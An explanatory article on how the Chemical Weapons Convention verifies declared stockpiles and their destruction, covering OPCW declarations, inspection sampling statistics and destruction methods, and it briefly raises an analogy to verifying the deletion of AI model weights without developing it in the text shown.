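# Verified destruction of declared chemical weapons stockpiles, and why deleting copied model weights cannot be verified the same way

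## The treaty, the weapons it covers and the states that declared them

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires every member state to destroy any it has under international inspection. It came into force on 29 April 1997 and is implemented by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an intergovernmental body in The Hague. At the end of 2024 the OPCW (2025) counted 193 member states; only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were not members. Eight members have declared stockpiles. On 7 July 2023 the OPCW (2023) announced that an American plant in Kentucky had destroyed the last munition from the eight stockpiles, bringing the total destroyed under its verification since 1997 to 72,304 tonnes.

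The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas in war, but states remained free to make and store it, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* notes that the Protocol, read with its reservations, bound the United States only not to use such weapons first. Members of the Convention undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, which also rules out retaliation in kind. A ban on use is largely self-enforcing because violations are visible, but a ban on possession requires a way to learn what each state has and confirm that it is gone.

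The same two needs arise when the thing to be eliminated is a computer file. A trained AI model consists of its weights, which are numbers stored in files. A government that agreed to delete a dangerous model would have to convince others that it had deleted the files and that nobody held a copy. How much the chemical precedent can help depends on its details, beginning with what it covers.

### What counts as a chemical weapon

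The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines a chemical weapon as any of the following, "together or separately": toxic chemicals and their precursors; munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm by releasing those chemicals; and equipment specifically designed for use directly with such munitions. A drum of sarin is therefore a chemical weapon even without a shell, and so is an empty shell designed to carry sarin.

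A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Two families make up most military stocks. Nerve agents, such as sarin and VX, disable the enzyme that switches off signals from nerves to muscles, so the muscles seize and the victim stops breathing. Blister agents, chiefly sulfur mustard, burn the skin, eyes and airways, often hours after exposure. A precursor is any reactant used at any stage in making a toxic chemical. The treaty covers precursors because some weapons are binary, meaning two less dangerous components react to form the agent only shortly before use or in flight.

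Read literally, this definition would cover much of the chemical industry, so it has an exception. Toxic chemicals and precursors are not weapons if their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and their "types and quantities" fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones (industry, farming, research, medicine), protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement, including riot control. Intention is hard to inspect, but an inspector can measure quantity more easily. A laboratory that works on protective masks can justify holding a few grams of nerve agent but not a tonne.

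The definition of the chemicals is therefore very wide. According to the American analysis, the drafters intended this so that it would cover agents not yet invented. It also covers ordinary substances used as weapons, such as chlorine, an industrial commodity that became a chemical weapon when Syrian government forces used it as one. The drawback is that nobody can tell from the label whether a tank of some chemical is a weapon.

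The definition is much narrower for hardware. A munition must be "specifically designed" for toxic chemicals, and the U.S. government reads "directly" in the clause on equipment as "solely". The definition excludes artillery and aircraft that can deliver chemical munitions but have other uses, as well as shells designed to spread smoke. A state that has destroyed every chemical weapon it declared may still own the guns that would have fired them and the factories that could make more.

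### Schedules and Categories

The Convention sorts chemicals into three Schedules and declared weapons into three Categories. The names are easy to confuse, but the two systems serve different purposes.

How closely the OPCW monitors a chemical in peacetime industry depends on its Schedule. Schedule 1 covers the nerve and blister agents and some of their immediate precursors. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) describes Schedule 1 chemicals as having very few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals have more, and industry often makes those on Schedule 3 in bulk. Of the 200 industrial inspections the OPCW carried out in 2024, 11 concerned Schedule 1 chemicals, 42 Schedule 2 and 10 Schedule 3. The other 137 were at plants that make chemicals not on any Schedule.

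A chemical can be a chemical weapon under the treaty without being listed in the Schedules. The Novichok nerve agents, which are of Soviet origin, are an example. One of them poisoned several people in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but member states did not add them to Schedule 1 until June 2020. They already fell under the general definition, because no permitted purpose covers poisoning people.

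*Weapons to waste*, a set of OPCW slides by Clapham and Tang, describes three categories of chemical weapons that a state has declared and must destroy. Category 1 weapons are based on Schedule 1 chemicals, and Category 2 weapons are based on other chemicals. Category 3 consists of unfilled munitions and devices, and equipment. The OPCW counts Category 3 items by the piece because they contain no agent to weigh.

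### Who decides

The OPCW has three organs, and most of the friction in the later history comes from the way the Convention divides work among them.

The Conference of the States Parties is the highest body of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It meets every year, and each member state has one vote. It adopts the budget, elects the Executive Council, appoints the Director-General, who heads the staff, and can take measures against a state in breach. On matters of substance, the chair first seeks consensus. If that fails, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours to try again, after which the Conference can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The Conference suspended some of Syria's rights and privileges in 2021. Syria regained them in July 2026, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

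The Conference elects the Executive Council's 41 members for two years. Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, Eastern Europe five, and the group of Western European and other states ten. One more seat rotates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. As a rule, 16 seats go to the countries with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, which also have a great deal to lose from careless inspection. The Council supervises the staff and approves the agreements under which inspectors work at particular sites. Decisions of substance require 28 votes, two thirds of all members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

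The Technical Secretariat is the staff, including inspectors, that carries out verification. Its members may not seek or take instructions from any government. If the Secretariat has a doubt about a state's compliance that it cannot resolve with that state, it must inform the Council. Its authority ends there, and the governments on the Council decide what to do. They can ask the state to correct the problem within a set time, refer the case to the Conference or, if the case is grave and urgent, take it directly to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council. A possessor state normally pays to destroy its weapons and to have inspectors verify the destruction.

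### The eight possessor states

The years in the table are those that Clapham and Tang give; the tonnages come from several places and are not equally good.

| Possessor state | Joined | Declared stock destroyed | Declared tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 2003 (see below) | 2007 | no separate figure |
| "A State Party" | 1997 | 2008 | no separate figure |
| India | 1997 | 2009 | no separate figure |
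| Syria | 2013 | 2016 | about 1,300 |
| Russia | 1997 | 2017 | about 41,000 |
| Iraq | 2009 | 2018 | remnants, outside the total |
| Libya | 2004 | 2018 | no separate figure |
| United States | 1997 | 2023 | 27,770 (Category 1) |

The 2003 date for Albania appears to be the year it declared its stockpile rather than the year it joined, since it ratified the treaty in 1994. The unnamed state asked the OPCW to treat its identity as highly protected information, and no OPCW document names it. The NZ Herald reported that it is widely believed to be South Korea.

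The American figure is exact because the OPCW (2024) published it to the kilogram (27,769.831 tonnes) when destruction ended. The Russian figure of 41,000 is rounded and comes from an older fact sheet by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group. It is, if anything, a little high, because subtracting the American stock from the world total for Category 1 leaves 42,724 tonnes for all the other states, including India and Syria. The same fact sheet puts the American stock at 31,000 tons, which is about 28,100 tonnes if those are short tons of 2,000 pounds, close to the OPCW's figure. On any of these numbers, Russia and the United States held more than nine tenths of everything declared. Albania, India, Libya and the unnamed state together held perhaps two or three thousand tonnes.

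The world totals at the end of 2023 were 70,493.640 tonnes in Category 1, 1,810.703 tonnes in Category 2, and 417,833 items in Category 3. The first two add up to the 72,304 tonnes the OPCW announced. According to its reports, that sum leaves out a thickening agent that Russia declared and the weapon remnants that Iraq declared, but includes 2.913 tonnes that states withdrew from their stocks for permitted purposes and did not destroy as weapons. Separate rules cover old chemical weapons (made before 1925, or made by 1946 and since decayed beyond use) and weapons that one state abandoned on another's territory. States are still destroying these weapons, above all the Japanese munitions left in China.

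The declared total changed over time. At the end of 2014 the OPCW (2015) had a declared total of 72,524.542 tonnes, some 220 tonnes more than the final figure, and counted seven possessor states, not including Iraq. States routinely amend their declarations. The United States submitted six amendments during 2023, the last numbered 83, while it was destroying its final few hundred tonnes. An amendment is therefore not in itself a sign of bad faith, though a state with something to admit also uses the same procedure.

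### Accurate and complete

The OPCW's claim that 100 per cent of the world's declared chemical weapons stockpiles have been destroyed covers only what states themselves reported. British diplomats still used the qualifier "declared" in November 2026, when the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* credited the Convention with ridding the world of "entire declared stockpiles".

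The OPCW asks that a declaration be accurate and complete. It is accurate if everything on the list exists as described, in the stated place and quantity. It is complete if the list includes everything the state has that the treaty requires it to declare. Destroying the declared weapons under inspection does not reduce any stock the state hid.

Inspectors check a declaration's accuracy by visiting the listed sites and counting the weapons there. These visits cannot establish that the declaration is complete, because a state could hold weapons at sites it did not list. Even an honest declaration can omit munitions, because the treaty lets a state leave out weapons that it buried on its territory before 1977 and that remain buried, as well as weapons dumped at sea before 1985.

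Syria's case shows that destroying a declared stockpile can leave undeclared weapons behind. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all of it. According to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, OPCW experts found undeclared aerial bombs and rockets in May 2026. The organisation still does not regard Syria's declaration as accurate and complete.

Russia's case is less clear. It had destroyed its declared stock by 2017, but the British government attributes the 2018 Salisbury poisoning to Russian operatives, which Moscow denies. If the attribution is right, the agent may have come from a store that Russia never declared, or from a small batch made later, which would breach the Convention but would not make the original declaration incomplete. In either case, inspectors could still have correctly verified the destruction of everything Russia declared.

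## Declaring a stockpile and checking the inventory

A state that joins the Convention must declare its chemical weapons within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it. Under Article III, every member must declare whether it has any, even if it has none. A government that hides a stockpile therefore has to lie in a formal document, which breaches the treaty. The OPCW uses the declarations as the baseline for planning its inspections and for checking destruction later.

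A state must declare the chemical weapons it owns or possesses, as well as any located in "any place under its jurisdiction or control". According to the U.S. government, the negotiators could not agree whether a state controls an agent developed by a company that it partly owns in another country, so they tied the phrase to places, which are easier to define. It covers a state's own territory, ships and aircraft under its flag, its military bases abroad and territory it occupies. A state must therefore still declare shells that it moves to one of its foreign bases, and it must also report any weapons that another government keeps on its soil.

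### What the declaration contains

Part IV(A) of the treaty's Verification Annex, published by the OPCW, specifies what a state must declare. For each storage site, the state gives the name, the geographical coordinates and a diagram showing the boundary and every bunker. For each chemical, it gives the scientific name, the structural formula and the total weight at that site. It also gives the type and calibre of munition or container, the number of items and the nominal weight of fill in each. For chemicals in bulk, it adds the purity, if known. For empty munitions, it gives the number, the volume each can hold and the intended chemical fill.

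Inspectors can check some of these entries against one another. If a state lists 10,000 shells with three kilograms of agent in each, it should also list 30 tonnes of that agent at the site. If it lists only 25 tonnes, it would have to explain the difference. The state also declares the location of every item through the coordinates and diagrams, so an inspector can go to a particular bunker and compare its contents with the entry.

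Other rules block ways to understate a stock. A state that has mixed chemicals must give the percentage of each and declare the whole mixture under the category of the most toxic one. Otherwise it could mix a nerve agent with something milder and declare the result as the milder substance. Binary weapons contain no finished agent while in storage, so the Annex designates one ingredient as the key component. States must count it as the weight of agent it would yield if all of it reacted, which means a binary sarin shell is declared as sarin.

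A state must also declare every transfer or receipt of chemical weapons since 1 January 1946 that exceeded one tonne of a chemical in a year, including the countries involved, the dates and, as precisely as possible, where the weapons are now. For transfers before 1970, it may submit an incomplete account if it explains the gaps. Two governments should report the same shipment, so the Technical Secretariat can compare their entries and pursue discrepancies, such as when one lists 50 tonnes sent to a neighbour and the neighbour lists nothing received. Most of the declaration describes only what a state has chosen to list, but its transfer records can point to weapons that another state left out. The declaration also names former production plants and weapons laboratories, which help investigators estimate how much a state should have had.

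Finally, the state submits a general plan for destruction that lists the schedule, the plants it will use, the types and approximate quantities of weapons each plant will handle, and the expected cost.

### The freeze on movement

By the time a state submits its declaration, it must have secured its storage sites with measures it chooses and stopped all movement of chemical weapons out of them, except to a destruction plant.

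Without the freeze, a count would be reliable only on the day inspectors made it. Suppose a state has sold 500 shells from one depot. After inspectors finished at a second depot, the state could truck 500 shells from there to the first and pass both inspections. The freeze makes any such convoy a violation, whatever it carries and whatever reason the state gives.

Old munitions leak and corrode, so the treaty lets the state continue standard maintenance while the Secretariat monitors it. Maintenance crews may not replace the agent or the munition bodies, or modify a munition's original characteristics. If crews could drain and refill shells, they could remove the agent during routine maintenance and return shells that looked untouched. The state must also arrange its weapons so that inspectors can reach them, since in a deep stack against a bunker wall they could reach only the front row.

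The freeze takes effect no later than the declaration, but a state may spend years deciding whether to join. During that time, it could move weapons to a hidden site before writing the list. The freeze would not prevent this, and the later inventory would not show that any weapons were missing.

### Counting, sealing and tagging

The OPCW's *Article IV*, the treaty's article on destroying weapons, requires a state to give inspectors access to its declared weapons immediately after it submits the declaration. The purpose of this first inspection is to confirm that the declaration is accurate, according to paragraph 37 of Part IV(A), as reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV*. The paragraph does not mention completeness. Inspectors verify the identity and quantity of the chemicals and the types and numbers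 of munitions.

Counting a large depot takes days, and during that time someone could carry shells from a counted bunker to an uncounted one. Inspectors therefore seal what they have counted. Nobody can open a seal without leaving visible damage, so the inspectors can see which bunkers they need to count again. They remove the seals after the inventory unless they and the state agree to leave them in place.

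Inspectors then return repeatedly for as long as the site holds weapons. The Secretariat chooses the sites and dates so that the state cannot predict them. Under the treaty, it gives 48 hours' notice, or less if there is an urgent problem to resolve, although the OPCW's *Three Types of Inspections*, a fact sheet revised in 2014, lists at least 24 hours for storage sites. Two days is too short to make thousands of convincing dummies, but it may be enough to bring back a truckload of shells from a nearby hiding place. The treaty therefore combines visits with monitoring by instruments left on site, on terms set out in a facility agreement negotiated for each site.

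When inspectors arrive, the state must tell them how many items of each type are in every storage building and, for most containers, the actual quantity of chemical inside. The inspectors may then count everything at the site, everything in buildings they select, or every weapon of a type they select, and check the result against the agreed records. They have unimpeded access to all parts of the facility and choose which items to examine.

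Inspectors also choose which munitions and containers to open for sampling. Drilling into a decades-old nerve agent shell in a storage bunker is dangerous, so the Annex lets the state wait until the shell is due for destruction, and no later than the end of the destruction programme. Until then, the shell carries a unique, tamper-evident tag. Without it, the state could use the delay, which may last years, to swap the chosen shell for a better one. At least four hours before a shipment leaves for the destruction plant, the state must notify the inspectors there and say whether it includes tagged items.

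The Blue Grass depot in Kentucky, which held the last American chemical munitions, shows how the routine worked. In April 2021 an OPCW team spent three days there and accounted for every weapon in storage, according to the Garrard Central Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Inspection A Success*. The team also checked the records of all munitions sent to the neighbouring destruction plant since the previous inspection, in October 2020. The October count minus those shipments should equal the April count. In a 2023 article with a similar headline, the newspaper reported that inspectors made their final visit on 9 August, a month after the plant destroyed its last munition, and confirmed that no chemical munitions remained in storage. Once the Secretariat has confirmed that a site is empty, it ends inspections there and removes its instruments.

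Establishing what was inside the shells was harder than counting them. The OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) reviewed about 1,300 inspections up to the end of 2002 and found that sampling had played a smaller part than the organisation expected, with "little or no role" in routine inspections outside the destruction plants. Inspectors also had approved instruments for examining a munition without opening it, but had problems with two of them. One was a spectrometer that fires neutrons at a shell and measures the radiation that comes back, which depends on the elements in the fill. Inspectors could not use it properly, and the OPCW returned it to the manufacturer. The other, which measures hydrogen, contained a radioactive source that made it hard to transport. In those years, inspectors usually could not firmly confirm what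 a shell contained until it reached the destruction plant, where every declared shell was due to go.

### How much a sample can show

Counting shells can reveal that one is missing, but not that one is a dummy filled with water. To find dummies, inspectors have to examine individual shells, and they may not have time to examine them all. The following example uses hypothetical numbers to show how much they can learn from a random sample.

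Suppose a state declares 10,000 shells but has secretly removed 100 of them or replaced them with dummies. The inspectors pick 300 entries at random from the list, then try to locate and examine each shell. They should sample from the list rather than the shelves, because a missing shell cannot be picked from a shelf. The chance that they find at least one missing or fake shell is 1 minus the chance that all 300 are present and genuine.

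The first shell they check is genuine with probability 9,900/10,000. If it is, 9,899 genuine shells remain among 9,999, so the second is genuine with probability 9,899/9,999, and so on for 300 shells:

P = 1 − (9,900/10,000) × (9,899/9,999) × … × (9,601/9,701) ≈ 0.953

The inspectors would therefore catch the state about 95 times in 100, after examining only 3 per cent of the stock. In general, for N declared shells of which D are missing or false, and a random sample of n:

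P = 1 − (N−D)/N × (N−D−1)/(N−1) × … × (N−D−n+1)/(N−n+1)

When the sample is a small part of the stock, 1 − (1 − D/N)ⁿ gives nearly the same answer. Here it gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95.1 per cent.

| Declared shells (N) | Missing or false (D) | Shells checked (n) | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 300 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 500 | 99% |
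| 10,000 | 10 | 300 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2,600 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 300 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 300 | 26% |

The chance that a sample reveals missing shells depends mainly on the fraction of the stock that is missing. A sample of 300 works as well for a stock of 100,000 as for one of 10,000 if 1 per cent is missing from both. This helps inspectors at very large depots, but it also means that the theft of 100 shells is much harder to detect in a stock ten times larger. To detect a small diversion, inspectors must examine a large share of any stock. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 10 fake shells among 10,000, they would need to examine about 2,600, more than a quarter of the stock. Inspectors therefore have to decide how many missing shells would matter before they can choose a sample size.

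If 10 dummies stay in the store and the inspectors draw a new random sample of 300 on each visit, their chance of finding at least one dummy rises from 26 per cent after one visit to about 95 per cent after ten.

The calculation holds only if the sample is random, which is why the treaty lets the inspectors choose the items. If the state chose the 300 shells, it would leave out the dummies, and the chance of finding one would be zero. Sampling whole buildings can also weaken the check. If the 10,000 shells are spread equally over ten bunkers and all 100 dummies are in one of them, inspectors who examine every shell in one randomly chosen bunker have a 10 per cent chance of finding the dummies. If they instead examined 1,000 shells chosen at random from the whole depot, they would almost certainly find at least one.

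It also assumes that an inspector who examines a dummy recognises it. If the test identifies only half of the dummies examined, the 95 per cent in the main example falls to about 78 per cent, so the early trouble with the instruments mattered. With bulk containers, a state could also draw off a quarter of the agent from each one without changing the number of containers. Inspectors can check for this by comparing the contents with the records of actual fill and purity.

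A clean sample does not prove that the stock is intact. If 10 shells were dummies, 300 checks would miss all of them about three times in four. But inspectors confirm the agent again at the destruction plant before the state gets credit for destroying it, so they could still catch a dummy they missed in storage. A state that removed 100 shells would face a high chance of detection on any visit where inspectors checked 300, and then the checks at the plant.

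### Weapons that are not on the list

The state supplied every N in the table. Suppose it owns 12,000 shells, declares 10,000, and keeps those 10,000 in perfect order. Then D is zero, every fraction in the formula equals 1, and the chance of finding anything wrong is zero, however large the sample. Inspectors could open all 10,000 declared shells, find the right agent in each, and honestly report that the declaration was accurate while the other 2,000 shells sat in a warehouse elsewhere.

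Inspectors might find undeclared weapons at a declared site, since they may enter every part of it, but a state that wanted to hide weapons would be unlikely to keep them there. Routine inspectors do not search elsewhere. The OPCW calls routine inspections "cooperative events" whose teams verify what a declaration contains and "do not adopt an investigative approach". Finding weapons missing from the declaration takes other tools and usually other information.

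The bombs and rockets that OPCW experts found in Syria in May 2026 fit this pattern. According to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), they were at several of the "high-priority undeclared locations" that a team searched with the backing of the new Syrian authorities. Inspectors could not have found them by sampling the stock that Syria declared in 2013, however large the sample.

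Under Article IV of the Convention, a state that discovers chemical weapons after its initial declaration must report them, secure them and destroy them under the same rules as the rest of its stockpile. The provision sets no time limit, and it applies whether the state overlooked the weapons or hid them. The exemption for weapons buried before 1977 lasts only while they "remain buried", so a state may have to report a shell that a construction crew digs up.

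Declarations should be easy to correct. If every late entry brought punishment, a government would have a motive not to report a forgotten bunker, and a new government would have a motive to keep quiet about what its predecessor hid. The drawback is that a state caught with hidden weapons can claim to have just discovered them. The Executive Council and the Conference then have to decide, as a political judgement, whether to believe it.

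After the finds in Syria, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the weapons now had to be formally declared and their destruction verified, according to UN News' *Syria*. Arab News reported that Syria's foreign minister said his government corrected the inherited declaration in June 2026, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions. In August, Syria destroyed 42 aerial bombs under OPCW supervision. Weapons that a state adds to its declaration are subject to the freeze, the inventory and the sampling.

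## How chemical agents and munitions are destroyed irreversibly

After inspectors have counted a declared stockpile, the state must destroy it. The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, defines destruction as a process that converts chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" to a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons, and that irreversibly makes munitions and devices "unusable as such". The word "essentially" applies only to the chemicals.

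Each state chooses its own method, but the treaty forbids dumping in any body of water, land burial and open-pit burning. After both world wars, armies sank ships loaded with unwanted weapons, buried munitions in trenches and burned agent in the open, according to *Critical evaluation of proven chemical weapon destruction technologies* (Pearson and Magee, 2002), a review for the international union of chemists. The United States last dumped chemical weapons at sea in the 1970s. Fishermen in the Baltic still often find drums of the dumped waste, the chemist Roberto Martínez Álvarez wrote in a magazine published by the OPCW (2014).

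The OPCW attributes the ban on dumping at sea, burial and open burning to the ecological damage these methods cause, but they would also fit the definition of destruction poorly. Sinking or burying a shell does not change what is inside. Open burning breaks down agent, but nobody can measure how much escapes in the smoke.

A state may destroy chemical weapons only at plants it has designated and equipped for the purpose, using a process that inspectors can verify. The state therefore sends the Technical Secretariat drawings of each plant, the flow rates, temperatures and pressures of the process, its designed efficiency, and an account of what happens to the products. If the Secretariat sees a problem, it consults the state about the design. These requirements make destruction slow and expensive, but as Martínez Álvarez has noted, no method is both easy and safe.

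### High-temperature methods

An intact shell cannot go into an ordinary furnace because the explosive inside it would detonate. Before incineration, machines therefore separate the agent from the explosives and the metal, a process Clapham and Tang call "drill and drain." The design of the weapons makes this difficult. According to Popular Science's *FYI*, nobody who worked on the M55, an American rocket filled with nerve agent, thought about how to open and drain it, because everyone expected to fire it.

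The agent burns in a primary furnace at more than 1,000°C. The gases pass to a second furnace, which destroys any remaining hazardous material. A scrubber then washes the gases with sodium hydroxide solution to neutralise the acids, and a filter catches fine ash and dust before the gases leave the stack.

Pearson and Magee describe the American version. A nozzle sprays the drained agent into a furnace at 1,480°C, and an afterburner keeps the gases at 1,090°C or more for two seconds. Machines slice the explosives open so that they burn in a second furnace instead of detonating. Drained shell bodies go to a third furnace for about two hours, including at least 15 minutes at 540°C, so that any agent left on the metal evaporates and burns. The plant then deforms the bodies to comply with the Convention and can sell them as scrap.

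For sarin, the overall reaction in the furnace is:

2 C₄H₁₀FO₂P + 13 O₂ → 8 CO₂ + 9 H₂O + P₂O₅ + 2 HF

When sarin burns, every two molecules react with thirteen of oxygen to form carbon dioxide, water, phosphorus pentoxide and hydrogen fluoride. The last two form acids, so the plant needs a scrubber. Hydrogen fluoride, for example, reacts with the scrubber's sodium hydroxide to form water and sodium fluoride, a salt. Burning destroys the sarin, but all of its phosphorus and fluorine leaves the furnace in other compounds.

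Lewisite, a blister agent, contains arsenic, a poisonous element that burning cannot destroy. The arsenic leaves the furnace as arsenic oxide, which the plant has to capture, convert to a salt and set in cement. Pearson and Magee considered agents containing arsenic poor candidates for ordinary incineration.

Detonation chambers destroy munitions without disassembling them. Operators place a whole munition in a sealed, armoured vessel, where heat, pressure or both destroy the shell, explosive and agent together. Clapham and Tang list three designs: the Explosive Destruction System, the Static Detonation Chamber and the Controlled Detonation Chamber. The resulting gases still need treatment, typically in a combustion chamber, a scrubber and a filter.

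Static detonation suits munitions that are hard to drain. Mustard in particular can thicken into a gel over decades of storage and stay in the shell when a machine tries to empty it. According to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, the American authorities at Blue Grass assigned more than 15,000 mustard shells to a static detonation chamber and chose a chemical process for the nerve agents.

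### Low-temperature methods

That process was neutralisation, in which operators drain the agent and mix it with a substance that breaks it down. The National Academies' *Assessment of Agent Monitoring Strategies* (2012) gives the method for the last two American plants: hot water for mustard, and hot caustic solution (a strong alkali such as sodium hydroxide in water) for the nerve agents sarin and VX. The reaction runs at around 90°C and ordinary pressure, so it needs no furnace or smokestack.

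The resulting liquid is much less toxic than the agent, but it is not harmless. VX is especially difficult to neutralise because one possible by-product is toxic and resists further reaction with water, so operators have to heat it again in concentrated sodium hydroxide. For all agents, the liquid then goes through one of several second treatments.

In biodegradation, bacteria digest the products of neutralisation. This works well for mustard because bacteria can consume its main neutralisation product. The plant at Pueblo, Colorado, which held only mustard, combined neutralisation with biotreatment and also used explosive destruction technologies, according to Army Technology.

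Supercritical water oxidation uses water above 374°C and about 220 times atmospheric pressure. Under those conditions, liquid and steam become indistinguishable, organic molecules dissolve and salts come out of solution. Highly reactive fragments of water and oxygen then break the organic compounds down to water, carbonate, sulfate, phosphate and nitrogen gas. The process is thorough, but it corrodes the reaction chamber. The Pentagon approved it for pilot testing at Blue Grass in 2003.

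Bituminisation mixes the neutralisation products with hot bitumen, the binder in road asphalt, and lets the mixture set into blocks. Unlike the other treatments, it traps the products instead of breaking them down. The OPCW leaflet *Chemical Weapons Destruction* describes the trapping as irreversible. Pearson and Magee noted in 2002 that researchers still had to establish how well the blocks would withstand water seeping through them. Plants can also combine the two families of methods by neutralising the agent, which removes most of the danger, and then burning the resulting liquid to remove the rest.

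### One sarin shell from bunker to scrap

Clapham and Tang use a 105 mm artillery shell filled with sarin in a teaching exercise. The fuze sets off the burster, an explosive charge that runs down the centre of the shell. The burster splits the steel body open and scatters the liquid sarin that surrounds the charge.

At the destruction plant, machines first remove the fuze and burster so that the shell cannot explode. The burster goes to its own treatment line. Because it sat in a metal tube, the agent stays sealed in the shell. The machines then pull out the tube and drain the sarin into a tank. The steel body goes to heat treatment and then to a press or cutter.

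By this stage, nobody could fire the shell, but the sarin in the tank is still a chemical weapon. It is now easier to steal in small amounts, since a missing litre of liquid is less obvious than a missing shell. The plant has to account for the agent until the reaction has destroyed it.

The first reaction attacks the part of the molecule that makes sarin so poisonous, a central phosphorus atom with a fluorine atom that comes off easily. In the body, sarin loses the fluorine and binds to the enzyme that switches off nerve signals. Water or alkali in the tank removes the fluorine, leaving a product that can no longer block the enzyme but is a Schedule 2 chemical.

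In the second reaction, water or alkali splits off another part of the molecule and leaves methylphosphonic acid, which is even less toxic but is also on Schedule 2. It is listed because it still contains the bond between phosphorus and carbon found in sarin, soman and VX. This bond is exceptionally stable and survives both reactions, and the Schedules cover compounds that contain it even when they are not very poisonous. Tabun, an older nerve agent, does not contain the bond, so complete neutralisation turns it into phosphoric acid, an ordinary industrial chemical.

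The liquid in the tank would therefore test negative for sarin and still not meet the treaty's definition of destruction, which requires a product unsuitable for making weapons. Low toxicity alone does not show that. The OPCW requires any reaction product that contains these Schedule 2 chemicals to be treated further, by burning, biological treatment or supercritical water oxidation. Incineration needs no such extra stage for the agent, because the furnace breaks the phosphorus-carbon bond along with the others.

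Blue Grass put real sarin shells through a similar sequence, though these were larger, at 8 inches (203 mm). The main plant began destroying them on 17 January 2020, according to Garrard Central Record's *Nerve Agent Destruction Begins at Blue Grass Army Depot* (2020), and finished on 11 May, according to its *Blue Grass Plant Completes First Munitions Destruction Campaign* (2020). The last shells included overpacked ones, which workers had sealed inside larger containers, the usual remedy for leaking munitions.

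### Speed, waste, leaks and verification

Liquid agent is quick to destroy once it is out of its munition. Clapham and Tang estimate that a transportable neutralisation unit, the kind that treated Syrian chemicals aboard the ship Cape Ray, can process 5 to 25 tonnes a day. At that rate, the roughly 2,600 tons at Pueblo would have taken between a few months and a year and a half. The plant took more than eight years, according to Chemical Processing's *U.S. Chemical Weapons Stockpile Nears End* (2023), because the agent was in more than 780,000 separate shells and mortar rounds. That is about 260 munitions a day. The comparison is inexact because Pueblo also had to start up a new plant and treat its waste, but it suggests that handling munitions took far more time than the chemistry.

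Going by the figures in Pearson and Magee, the incineration plant on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific destroyed about half a tonne of agent a day over ten years. The incineration plant at Tooele in Utah averaged about 2.7 tonnes a day in its first four and a half years. Pueblo, which used neutralisation, destroyed about 0.8 tonnes a day. Proportionally, the two incinerators' rates differed more from each other than either did from Pueblo's.

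The methods differ more clearly in other ways:

| Method | Main waste | Leaking or jammed munitions | What inspectors can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incineration | Ash, slag, salty brine, scrap metal | Plant must still open and drain them | Drained agent on its way to the furnace |
| Detonation chamber | Metal fragments, gases that need cleaning | Can go in whole | Each munition entering the chamber |
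| Neutralisation with second treatment | Large volumes of liquid, then salts, sludge or solid blocks | Plant must still open and drain them | Agent entering a tank, then the contents of the tank |

Leaking munitions are better suited to the detonation chamber, because opening a corroded shell exposes the plant to its contents. However, nobody measures the agent before the shell is detonated. Inspectors can count the shells, but they have to rely on the declaration for what each one held unless they have examined the fill by some other means. Draining the shells first gives inspectors a liquid they can weigh and sample.

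Neutralisation also lets operators test the liquid before they release it, because they work in batches and can hold each one in a tank. Gas from a furnace leaves through the stack within seconds, and monitors there can stop the plant only after they detect agent. But inspectors have more to follow with neutralisation, because the product is still a listed chemical until the second treatment, which may take place in another building or at another site.

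By 2002, incineration had a longer record than neutralisation. Pearson and Magee counted more than 20,000 tonnes of agent destroyed over the previous 40 years, over 80 per cent of it by incineration. No agent was detected in the stack gases during 40 test runs at the American plants. The United States switched to neutralisation at Pueblo and Blue Grass more because of public opposition to incinerators than because of any doubt that they destroyed the agent.

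### What "essentially" concedes

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not explain what "irreversible" means. John Walker, who worked on the Convention for the British Foreign Office from 1985 to 2020, discusses the word in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* (2024). He thinks it is clear enough to a chemist that the process is intended to break the bonds that make up the toxic chemical. In some cases, it might be feasible to recover basic ingredients from the waste, but it would be easier to start afresh. He believes this is what the negotiators meant.

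On this reading, irreversibility depends on how hard it would be to turn the waste back into a weapon. No process can remove the atoms, and a state that wanted new sarin could find phosphorus and fluorine elsewhere, but the salts from a destroyed shell would not make the sarin any easier to produce. Experts on nuclear disarmament have defined irreversibility in a similar way. Mayhew (2025), drawing on nuclear safeguards, suggests that irreversible disposal can mean making the material "practically irrecoverable for nuclear use".

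A state must destroy all of the agent. "Essentially" refers only to how hard the change is to undo, so it does not cover a kilogram of sarin left unchanged at the bottom of a tank.

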